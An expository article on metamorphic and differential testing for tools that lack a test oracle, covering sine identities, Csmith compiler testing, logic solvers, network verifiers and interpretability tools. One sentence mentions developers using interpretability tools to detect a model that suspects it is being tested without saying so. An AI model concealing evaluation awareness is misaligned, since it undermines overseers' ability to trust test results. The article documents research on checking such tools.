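# Metamorphic and differential testing of analysis tools that lack a test oracle

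## Why some tools cannot be tested against known answers

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are ways to test software when nobody knows the right output beforehand. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs one program on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. In differential testing, a tester runs several programs that should produce matching outputs on the same input and investigates any mismatch. Both methods suit analysis tools, meaning programs that take another program, a formula or a neural network as input and output a translation of it or a claim about it. Examples include compilers and newer software meant to explain what happens inside an AI model. People rely on these tools for work they can't do themselves, so they have trouble checking the results.

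### Tests and test oracles

A test consists of an input, a program to run on it, the output, and a verdict on whether that output is correct. The test oracle is whatever supplies the verdict. (William Howden introduced the term in 1978, and it is unrelated to "oracle" as a name for a question-answering AI.) *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the function gets 1900 and returns "false". To judge that output correct, a tester has to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The calendar rule is public, so this oracle takes almost no effort to obtain.

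Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the subject, give a more exact definition. An oracle is a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the program and what the program did in response, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, so for some records it returns nothing. To say how good an oracle is, they compare it with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has outside trivial cases. Write D(a) for "the oracle accepts behavior a" and G(a) for "behavior a really is correct". Then:

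- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it accepts nothing wrong.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it rejects nothing right.

An oracle for a leap-year function might check only that any year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. This oracle is complete because it never rejects a correct answer. But it isn't sound, because if the function wrongly reported 1900 as a leap year, the oracle would accept the mistake, since 1900 is divisible by 4. Checks that stand in for a missing oracle tend to be like this one, so the tester learns something definite from a rejection but much less from an acceptance.

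Analysis tools can also be described as sound or complete. A verifier is a tool that tries to establish that some property holds. It is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and complete if it can confirm every property that does hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that returns "unknown" for everything is sound.

### The oracle problem

Often the right answer is unknown or takes too much work to obtain. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" gave the classic account of this difficulty, which is called the oracle problem. She counted a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. One of her cases, which Barr and colleagues quote, is the program that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

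People can and do test programs called "non-testable", but they can't compare each output with an expected one, so the label is slightly unfortunate. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) drew on 137 papers about automated ways to test such programs and found five families of technique: comparing separately written versions, metamorphic testing, assertions (conditions that an output must meet), oracles built by machine learning, and statistical tests. Metamorphic testing had received the most research.

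Barr and colleagues classify research on test oracles by where the oracle comes from. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, and the largest group, 317, concerned *specified* oracles, which check a program against a formal description of what it should do. A stack, for example, is a store from which the last item in is the first item out. Its description might include the rule that pushing an item onto a stack that has room for it and then popping it gives back the original stack. A tester can perform both operations and compare the result with the original. But most programs have no formal specification, and existing specifications tend to fall out of date.

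Another 245 publications dealt with *derived* oracles, which testers build from documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second program that someone else wrote for the same job, or a known relation between outputs. Both methods introduced above use derived oracles. A derived oracle has the faults of its source. As Mughal and Bilal note, an oracle that takes the code's current behavior as its standard will catch later changes but miss any bug already present.

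*Implicit* oracles (76 publications) rely on the fact that some events, such as crashes, are almost always faults in any program. They need no knowledge of the program's purpose, so they are well suited to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for failures. An exception is a system designed to find crashes, where a crash may be the desired result.

The remaining 56 publications concern what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge. Human judgment is slow and can be wrong. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Staats and others of Daikon, a tool that infers likely general properties of a program from its runs. People misclassified half of the incorrect properties that Daikon inferred from a set of Java programs.

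Language models are now also used to write oracles or to act as oracles themselves. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, just over half describe oracles that reach a verdict without a specification, and in some of these the verdict rests only on what the model learned in training. They advise asking what one could cite to defend such an oracle's verdict, which is also a good question to ask about analysis tools.

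### Four tools and four questions

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a processor can run. The machine code is correct if, on every input, it behaves in a way that the definition of the programming language allows. This is hard to check because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every pair. A tester can run the machine code on sample inputs, but that covers only those inputs, and the tester still has to know what the program should have printed. An implicit oracle will catch a compiler that crashes, but not one that finishes normally and emits code that computes a sum incorrectly.

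A logic solver takes a formula and reports whether any assignment of values to its variables makes the formula true. If the solver finds such an assignment, it can print it, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. A report that the formula is unsatisfiable is harder to check because it covers every possible assignment. The formula "x or y, and not x, and not y" has only four, which can be checked by hand, but a formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰. Some solvers also print a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, but such proofs aren't available for every solver or every kind of formula.

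A neural network verifier takes a network and a property, for instance that no small change to a certain photograph will alter the label the network gives it. When the verifier reports that the property fails, it can supply an altered photograph as a counterexample, and a tester can check it by running the network on it. When the verifier reports that the property holds, a tester can't confirm this by trying every altered photograph, because there are far too many. An unsound verifier may print the same verdict as a sound one on the same network, and nobody will know it is unsound until someone finds a counterexample it missed.

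Verdicts from solvers and verifiers are hard to check when they claim that something doesn't exist, as "unsatisfiable" and "no counterexample" do. Such a verdict is still either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. The same applies to "this machine code is correct", apart from some ambiguity in language standards.

An interpretability tool takes a neural network, and usually some inputs, and reports what the network represents or how it computes. For example, a tool might report that a certain pattern of internal activity is a language model's feature for refusing a request. It is much less clear in this case what one could check to confirm that the network really uses that feature.

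### Inside a neural network

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, whereas activations change with every input. Neurons work in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. A common two-step block, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), turns a list of activations h into W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants also set by training, and σ is the nonlinear function.

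Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A compiler can be tested against a language standard, but nobody has written an equivalent document for the inside of a trained network.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two steps. Attention heads first move information between token positions, and then an MLP processes each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream after any layer equals its starting value plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. This is convenient for interpretability because researchers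 can split the sum into its parts and study what each component added.

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, and one neuron often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are typically directions in the space of activations, so each feature is a particular mixture of many neurons. One popular explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues describe both superposition and the idea that concepts correspond to directions as hypotheses.

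### What interpretability tools report

The oldest kind of tool output is the attribution, a score for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to the model's output. For a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution might be a list of the prompt's words and their scores, ideally with "France" near the top.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out some behavior. The output looks like a wiring diagram, where the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and the arrows show how information flows between them. In a well-known small example, two attention heads work together to let a model pick up patterns from its prompt. In one line of work, researchers count a circuit as a success if its components alone can recover the full model's performance on a set of test questions.

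A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate another network's activations h as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. That is, h ≈ Wz, where the columns of W are the directions and z holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimizes ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. For each token, the user sees a short list of active features, each with its strength and a label in ordinary language. Another language model usually writes the label from the texts that activate the feature most.

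Some newer tools skip the list and answer in prose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe two: natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of a given activation, and activation oracles, which are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. (These are oracles in the question-answering sense. They need a test oracle as much as any other tool does.)

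### When nobody has defined the right answer

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. One can partly test a tool's report against this definition by strengthening or suppressing the structure and checking whether the model's behavior changes. But several structures may meet the definition at once. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but this direction may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or the whole of it. If one tool reports this direction and another reports something else that also steers refusals, both may well meet the definition, so it can't be used to decide which one is the feature that the network uses.

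Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), asks whether the circuit a method finds is unique, and notes that the field has no accepted measure of how faithful or complete an explanation is.

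The available measurements tend to test something close to correctness rather than correctness itself. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, one can substitute the reconstructed activations into the original model and measure how much its performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the training compute. A loss that large is a fair reason to think the dictionary missed something. But a perfect score wouldn't show that the dictionary was correct, because a big enough dictionary could reconstruct everything by giving each data point its own entry, which would explain very little.

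Some interpretability tools do have an exact right answer. If someone defines a component's contribution as the change in the output when its activation is replaced with another value, the correct attribution is a definite number. Computing it takes roughly one run of the model per component, which is impractical for large models with many components, so people use faster approximations. As with a compiler, the right answer exists but takes too much computation to find in every case. Whether the exact attribution is what anyone wanted to know is a separate question. Researchers can also build a toy network by hand, or compile a simple program into weights, so that they know how the network works. It is uncertain how far success on such a network carries over to a large model that nobody designed.

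Karvonen and colleagues argue that these tools are most needed where nothing else can check their answers, which makes the lack of known answers a more serious problem. They give the example of developers using interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but hasn't said so. In these cases, there is no record of the true answer, and developers have presented most such findings with caveats about how far to trust them.

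The lack of a definition of correct output also affects which substitute tests are possible. A compiler tester can use the language definition to determine whether two source programs mean the same thing, and so work out what must hold between the two outputs without knowing either one. For an interpretability tool, someone must first argue that any correct report would satisfy the proposed relation, and the tool's builder may reasonably disagree.

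## How metamorphic relations replace the expected answer

A simple case for metamorphic testing is a program that computes the sine of an angle in radians. The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for every angle, so a tester can check the program without looking up any correct values. The tester runs it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 ≈ 1.9076, then compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

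Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed and named this method in *Metamorphic Testing*. At the time, testers usually made no further use of a test once the program had passed it. Chen and colleagues wanted to turn passed tests into new ones aimed at errors the originals had missed. They also pointed out that the method needs no test oracle, which is now its best-known feature. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) note in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that programmers had checked numerical software against identities before 1998. Metamorphic testing extends that idea to any kind of relation.

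### The definition and the procedure

Let f be the function that a program P should compute. In its simplest form, a metamorphic relation consists of:

- a transformation t, which turns a source input x into a follow-up input t(x);
- a relation S that must hold between f(x) and f(t(x)) for every x that the transformation applies to.

In the sine example, t(x) is π − x and S is equality. The tester doesn't know f(x), but can check whether S holds between P(x) and P(t(x)), as it must if P computes f correctly.

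*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, defines a metamorphic relation more generally, as a necessary property of f over two or more inputs and their outputs. Formally, it is a set R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ with n ≥ 2, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what f is. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is also necessary, but it is an assertion rather than a metamorphic relation because it concerns one input at a time.

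A test then takes five steps:

1. Choose a source test, usually at random or from an existing test suite.
2. Apply the transformation to get the follow-up test.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Check whether the two outputs stand in the required relation.
5. Investigate any violation.

A computer can do the first four steps thousands of times without help. The last step takes more judgment, because the fault may lie in the program, the relation, or the code that performs the transformation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations, of which on average 62% were real faults in the language models. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. If a program rewords a sentence and accidentally changes its meaning, a model is right to answer differently. False alarms also occurred when a question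 had several good answers. A model might describe David Bowie's relation to "Space Oddity" as "singer" on one run and "author" on the next, and the automatic comparison could count this as a violation.

### Three faulty sine programs

The sine can be defined as the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, and a program that adds up the terms might stop too early, say after three. For x = 1.234 it would then return 0.9447 instead of 0.9438, an error nobody would spot by eye. But for π − x it would return 0.9612, which violates the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x). The violation doesn't show which output is wrong, and in this case both are.

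Now suppose that another program returns twice the sine. It outputs 1.8876 for 1.234 and 1.8876 again for 1.9076, so it passes, although it is wrong everywhere except at multiples of π, where the sine is zero. A different identity exposes it: sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. The program returns 0.6609 for π/2 − 1.234, and 1.8876² + 0.6609² is 4. The same happens for every x, since doubling the outputs quadruples their squares. (An assertion that outputs lie between −1 and 1 would also catch this program at 1.234. It would not catch one that returned half the sine, whereas the squares would then add up to ¼.)

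A program that ignores its input and always returns 1/√2 (about 0.7071) satisfies both identities, so the two together are not enough. A relation such as sin(x + π) = −sin(x) would expose it. The table shows each program's results at x = 1.234.

| Program | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | sin(x + π) = −sin(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series cut off after three terms | Violated: 0.9447 and 0.9612 | Violated, narrowly: 1.0016 | Violated: 3.7793, not −0.9447 |
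| Twice the sine | Holds | Violated: 4 | Holds |
| Always 0.7071 | Holds | Holds | Violated: 0.7071, not −0.7071 |

*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment of this kind with a faulty sine program. The program gave correct answers at 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2, the values a tester would probably know by heart. The experiment used these five values as source tests for ten relations. The program violated sin(x) = sin(π − x) for two of the five and a longer identity involving three angles for all five. It never violated the identity with the squares, which works well against doubling. Testers usually want several different relations because it is hard to know in advance which one will expose a fault.

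### Forms of relation

The simplest form is **invariance**, P(t(x)) = P(x), where the output must stay the same when t changes the input. In their 1998 report, Chen and colleagues used a program that solves systems of linear equations. Changing the order of the equations can't change the solution. They gave a faulty version of the program three equations whose solution is (0, 0, ⅓), which it solved correctly. When they swapped the last two equations, it reported that there was no solution. The usual check, substituting the program's answer back into the equations, would have found nothing wrong on the original input.

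**Equivariance** means that the output must change to match the change in the input: P(t(x)) = t′(P(x)), where t′ is the matching change to the output. If the tester swaps the coefficients of the second and third unknowns in the same system, the solution must become (0, ⅓, 0). A tester who required invariance here would report a fault in a correct program.

Sometimes a tester knows only the direction in which an output should move. In a **monotonic** relation, a change to the input may raise the output but not lower it, or the reverse. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword should never increase the number of results. A Google search for "metamorphic" gave them about 4.2 million results, and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380. These counts satisfy the relation, but so would any second count up to about 4.2 million. Relations differ in tightness, meaning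 how hard they are to satisfy by chance, and inequalities tend to be looser than equations.

**Inverse** relations use two operations that should undo each other, such as encrypting and decrypting a message: decrypt(encrypt(x)) = x. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in which the encryption code ignored the user's key and used a default one. The output is hard to judge on its own because encrypted text is meant to look like gibberish, but decrypting it with the user's key doesn't return the original message. Inverse relations can still miss a bug if both operations do nothing, because the message then comes back intact.

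In a **composition** relation, the output for a whole must agree with the outputs for its parts. If a program reports that the shortest path from a to b runs through c, then the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the shortest distance from a to b. The tester can't write these follow-up tests in advance, because c comes from the output of the source test.

Testers can also compose relations by using the follow-up test of one as the source test of another. For example, replacing x by π − x and then adding π gives 2π − x, so sin(2π − x) = −sin(x). Checking only the composed relation saves a run, but the program never runs on π − x, so the test misses any error there.

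### Where relations come from

Mathematics is the safest source of relations, because testers can prove a relation before using it. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) makes this argument for optimization, where a program seeks the best plan within given limits. In most fields, people guess, mine or crowdsource relations and can't be sure they are valid, but optimization theory supplies an endless number of provable ones. For example, adding another limit can never reduce the cost of the cheapest plan.

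Specifications are another source of metamorphic relations, and how they are written affects which relations are easy to find. If sine is specified by its infinite series, sin(−x) = −sin(x) is easy to see because every term contains an odd power of x. Deriving sin(π − x) = sin(x) from the series takes difficult algebra, as the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues points out, but it follows directly from the geometric definition. In *Dreaming up Metamorphic Relations*, Lascu, Windsor and colleagues recommend searching documentation for simple operations that are special cases of complicated ones or can be expressed in terms of others. For instance, a mod b (the remainder after division) equals a − b·(a/b) if the division drops fractions. They found a bug in the logic solver Z3 by rewriting formulas this way.

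Other relations require knowledge of the field. For example, in a network that models how genes influence one another, adding a connection of strength zero should change nothing. Testing this relation exposed a real fault in a program for analyzing such networks.

Some methods make the search for metamorphic relations more systematic. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 75 papers on the subject, 57 of them from 2019 or later. One of the most widely applicable methods, METRIC, divides the possible inputs into classes based on the specification and presents the tester with pairs of classes. For each pair, the tester decides whether the outputs must have some definite relationship. This makes testers less likely to overlook a relation, but they still have to recognize it themselves.

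Mining relations takes less human effort. One method runs the program many times and searches for equations that its inputs and outputs satisfy in every run. These equations describe the program's current behavior, which may include bugs, so researchers call them "likely" relations until an expert confirms them. Another method searches tests that programmers have already written. In *Can Metamorphic Relations be Automatically Discovered?*, Xu, Terragni and colleagues (2023) searched about a million tests from 4,068 Java projects and found that 1.26% (over 12,000) contained a metamorphic relation, such as decompress(compress(x)) = x. More than four-fifths of the projects had none.

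Language models can propose metamorphic relations from documentation or code. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies. In an early one, ChatGPT suggested relations for nine systems, and many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. In a larger one, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced many correct relations for 37 systems, including some that human testers had missed, along with others that were plausible but incorrect. Both models are now several generations old, so the share of wrong relations may well be lower today. Someone still has to find the wrong ones, which takes longer when they are plausible.

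More recent work tries to automate this checking too. Xu and colleagues' tool, MR-Coupler, looks for pairs of related operations in a program, such as encrypt and decrypt, and uses a language model to write a metamorphic test for each pair. It then deliberately damages copies of the program and keeps a test only if the original passes more often than the damaged copy, or if both always pass. Depending on the language model, the tool produced at least one valid test for 91 to 98 of 100 operations, and between 5.5% and 14.2% of the runnable tests were false alarms. The tests also found 22 of 50 real bugs from the projects' histories.

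These are good results, but they depend on the assumption that the current program is mostly right. Xu and colleagues counted a test as valid if the latest version of the project passed it, so a test that exposed a bug still present in that version would have counted as a false alarm. That assumption is reasonable for mature software with many users, but much less so for a new tool whose correctness is in doubt.

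*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using language models to add metamorphic relations to existing programs that run fuzzing, which could then detect wrong outputs as well as crashes. *SANE* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write relations for testing language models that judge other models' work. It records which candidate relations pass each stage of validation.

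### Rounding error and randomness

Even a correct sine program may fail an exact check of sin(x) = sin(π − x), because computers store most numbers only approximately. The tester should instead require |P(x) − P(π − x)| ≤ ε, where P(x) is the program's output for x and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the series cut off after three terms still fails at x = 1.234, since its two outputs differ by about 0.0165, but it would pass with ε = 0.02.

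The right tolerance can depend on the input. Around ten billion, neighboring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are about two millionths apart. If x is ten billion, rounding can therefore change π − x by up to about a millionth, and its sine by about as much. A correct program could then fail a test with ε = 10⁻⁹ solely because the transformation introduced a rounding error. Testers can avoid this by allowing for the largest possible rounding error in ε, or by choosing source tests for which the error stays small.

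Randomness is harder to deal with, since many tools give different answers to the same input. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can do this even on settings that should make them deterministic, because of details of the software and hardware that run them. So before attributing a difference to the transformation, the tester should rerun the tool on the unchanged input to see how much its output varies.

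Suppose a tool gives scores between 0.60 and 0.66 in 19 runs on the same input. If an irrelevant change to the input then produces a score of 0.64, there is no sign of a fault, but a score of 0.80 would be suspicious. Even if the change makes no difference, the new score will fall outside the original range 10% of the time, because each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With n original runs, the chance is 2/(n + 1). Reporting every score outside the range as a violation would therefore produce about 100 false alarms in 1,000 such tests.

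A better method is to run the tool many times on both inputs and compare the two sets of outputs with a statistical test. Segura and colleagues describe this as statistical metamorphic testing, and researchers have used it to find faults in a healthcare simulation. The threshold for reporting a violation has to be stricter when there are many tests, and it helps to repeat any suspicious comparison with fresh runs.

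Some tools let the user fix the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. Reruns on the unchanged input then agree exactly, but the transformed input may cause the tool to use its random numbers in a different order, so that the outputs differ by chance even with the same seed. The reruns should therefore use different seeds. If the scores on the unchanged input then range from 0.2 to 0.9, a metamorphic test will detect only very large faults, and the tool's output varies too much for anyone to rely on a single run.

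## Differential testing of compilers and solvers

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave differential testing its name and described how Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used it on compilers for the C programming language. A test goes as follows:

1. Generate a random program.
2. Compile it with each of the compilers.
3. Run each compiled version and record what it prints.
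4. Compare the outputs, and set the program aside for investigation if they differ.

The compilers should agree because they all implement the same language, so the tester doesn't have to work out by hand what a random program should print, which would be very tedious. Most programs produce no mismatch, but a computer can run millions of them through the compilers.

The test programs have to be reasonably good. McKeeman distinguishes seven levels of quality, starting with random characters, which rarely get past a compiler's first stage. Programs at the top level obey the rules of C, resemble programs that people write, and print enough output to reveal differences between compilers. The tests found some surprisingly simple errors. One compiler gave a wrong answer for an expression that equals x/x when x is not zero and 1 otherwise, and so should always equal 1.

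### Compilers, optimization levels and versions

A tester doesn't always need several separate compilers. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Compiler Testing*, a survey of the literature, list three kinds of comparison: between compilers, between versions of one compiler, and between its optimization levels. (Optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster, and users can usually choose how much of it the compiler does.)

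A comparison can only reveal errors in the parts that differ. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux. For a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, it produced code that returned "true" at every optimization level, so comparing the levels would have missed the bug. Ubuntu's copy contained many changes, and the standard version of GCC handled the function correctly, so comparing the two versions would have exposed the bug.

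In *Finding Compiler Bugs through Cross-Language Code Generator and Differential Testing*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated programs that mix related languages, such as Java and Kotlin, and compiled them with a recent and an earlier release of the same compiler. In one case, a Kotlin release rejected a valid program that another accepted. They found 24 confirmed bugs this way, in compilers for four languages. Releases can also differ on purpose, so someone still has to check whether a mismatch is an intended change.

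### Programs with only one meaning

A mismatch reveals a compiler bug only if the language gives the program a single meaning. Suppose x holds the largest number that fits in an ordinary C integer, usually 2,147,483,647, and a program tests whether x + 1 is greater than x. The sum doesn't fit, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then. One compiler may emit code that performs the addition, which typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the test comes out false. Another may treat sums as always fitting and replace the test with "true". Both compilers follow the standard, so it would be a mistake to report a bug.

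The 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behavior. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose consistently. For example, a compiler may evaluate a function's two arguments in either order, which matters if evaluating one changes the value of the other.

Yang and colleagues built a program generator, Csmith, that avoids all of these problems. It prevents some by how it constructs programs, such as by giving variables an initial value and never letting a function call itself. It prevents others by analyzing the program while writing it. Csmith tracks where each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) might point and discards new code that could make the program use an invalid address. Other problems depend on values that arise only when the program runs, so Csmith puts arithmetic inside small functions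 that guard against overflow and forces array indexes to stay within bounds. When the generated program finishes, it prints a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables.

McKeeman's system checked for undefined behavior only after a mismatch. It regenerated the program with checks around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed. Csmith's approach takes more work to implement, but nearly every mismatch it produces is worth investigating.

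The generator can have bugs too. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), a post from the makers of a C analyzer, describes how the analyzer caught development versions of Csmith generating programs with undefined behavior, even though those programs had compiled and run without apparent problems. Csmith was also exposing bugs in the analyzer at the time.

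### What Csmith found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 C compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, accounted for 281 of the bugs. In 186 of those, the compiler crashed or failed in another way that a tester can notice without comparing outputs. The other 95 were wrong-code bugs, which differential testing is meant to find. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

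Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong-code bugs there too, including six in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. In one of these, the compiled code evaluated −1 ≤ x as false, even though x was always 0 or 1. Two other bugs made CompCert emit an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof relied on a formal description of the processor that omitted this limit because its author expected a later tool to catch such numbers, which it did.

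Csmith also found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most of the optimizing happens, but it found none in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports, Csmith found no wrong code in about six years of processor time. These results are good evidence for verification, but they also show that a proof covers only the parts and assumptions that someone wrote down.

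McKeeman reports that developers often dismissed these bugs with remarks such as "Nobody would do that". To measure how much such bugs affect ordinary software, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, compiled 309 packages, over ten million lines of code, with and without each of 27 wrong-code bugs that random testing had found in LLVM. Almost half of the bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, but they caused only two failures in the packages' own tests. Bugs reported by users or found through formal verification did no more damage. Test suites miss some failures, so the true effect may be larger. Yang and colleagues also know of eight cases in which an application developer independently ran into a bug they had found. Still, a mature compiler can contain hundreds of bugs and translate nearly all ordinary code correctly,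 so a bug count is a poor measure of how far to trust a tool in normal use.

### From a mismatch to a bug report

If a generated program prints one checksum when compiled with GCC and all the other compilers agree on a different one, the tester can suspect GCC by majority vote. Voting is a rule of thumb, but it worked well for Yang and colleagues. They never saw a majority of compilers, or even two unrelated ones, give the same wrong answer, though they would have missed a wrong answer shared by all of them.

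A vote among compilers won't persuade GCC's developers, who have no reason to spend hours reading a huge random program. They need a program small enough that anyone can work out the correct result, which then replaces the vote as the test oracle. Yang and colleagues give one for a GCC bug. A loop starts with y = 1 and repeats as long as y is less than 8. Each pass sets y to 4 and then adds 7. After one pass y should be 11, which ends the loop, but the code GCC generated left y at 8. The compiler had moved a calculation out of the loop to save time, while still relying on an equation that was no longer true after the move.

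Shrinking a test program that triggers a failure is largely automatic. McKeeman's system tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It kept a change if the failure persisted and undid it otherwise, stopping when no further simplification worked. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

Undefined behavior also causes trouble when reducing test cases. If the reducer deletes the line that initializes a variable, the program may print different output under different correct compilers. Because the outputs still differ, the reducer keeps the change, and the tester ends up with a short program that isn't evidence of a compiler bug. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, found that the standard method often produced C programs that were invalid in this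 way or still too large. Their reducer, C-Reduce, works with analysis tools that detect undefined behavior. Even so, a reduced program may trigger a different bug from the original, and reducing a single program can take hours.

The tester also has to recognize duplicates, because random testing keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it. Crashes are fairly easy to group by where in the compiler they occur, but wrong-code bugs leave no such trace. In *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,235 failing programs that came from only 29 distinct bugs in GCC 4.3.0. Two weeks of testing the much newer GCC 13.1.0 produced 42 failing programs from seven bugs.

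Zhou and colleagues grouped the programs by bisection, a binary search through the compiler's history for the change that first made a program fail. Programs that began to fail at different changes probably expose different bugs, so the researchers ordered the programs to favor changes far apart in time and measured how many a developer would have to examine. The first 64 programs revealed 24 of the 29 bugs, but finding all 29 took 1,027 programs on average, only slightly fewer than in a random order.

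The main reason was that a single large change can introduce several bugs, which bisection lumps together. Bisection can also split one bug into two, since a later change may expose an old mistake. Zhou and colleagues added a second clue, the smallest set of optimizations that still triggers the failure. This cut the average from 1,027 to 176, compared with 453 and 490 for two earlier methods that analyze the programs and the compiler in much more detail. With perfect grouping it would be 29, so developers who want to find every bug still have to look at many duplicates.

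### Newer ways to test compilers

According to *FunFuzz* (2026), Csmith now struggles to find new defects in the latest versions of GCC and Clang. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (Barany, 2017) points out that much of the code Csmith generates computes results that the program never uses. Compilers delete such code early, which can reduce several hundred lines to ten machine instructions and leaves little code to test the later optimizations.

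But the compilers still have plenty of bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) describes a tool that collects program features involved in past bugs and has a language model write new programs that combine them. The tool found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which developers have confirmed 106. So Csmith's lack of success probably means developers have fixed most of the bugs it can find.

Google now uses AI agents to test XLA, a compiler that translates machine-learning programs to run on Google's own chips. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) explain in *XLA from the Trenches* that a silent compiler error can ruin a training run costing millions of dollars while looking like ordinary instability. Google already had a system that tries many compiler settings to find the fastest. Cano and colleagues made it also compare each setting's numerical output with that of the default setting. The comparison allows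 small differences because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

The agents read the compiler's code, write tests aimed at particular parts of it, and propose fixes, which human maintainers must approve. They also check whether a mismatch comes from an invalid test. For example, a test might sum a list starting from a number other than zero. The rules for XLA programs don't allow this, so the compiled program and the reference may legitimately differ. An agent then corrects the generator instead of filing a report. To find out whether a bug matters in practice, agents add a check to the faulty code and compile production models to see if any reach it. The effort has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review.

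In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) use a language model only once, at the start, to label the expressions in existing programs with their types. Conventional software then swaps in other expressions of the same type, and on average 96% of the resulting programs are valid. In six months they reported 135 bugs in 27 tools for 21 languages. Of these, 128 were new, and developers have confirmed 107 and fixed 74. Some of the bugs, such as one that crashed the standard Go compiler, can be detected without a comparison.

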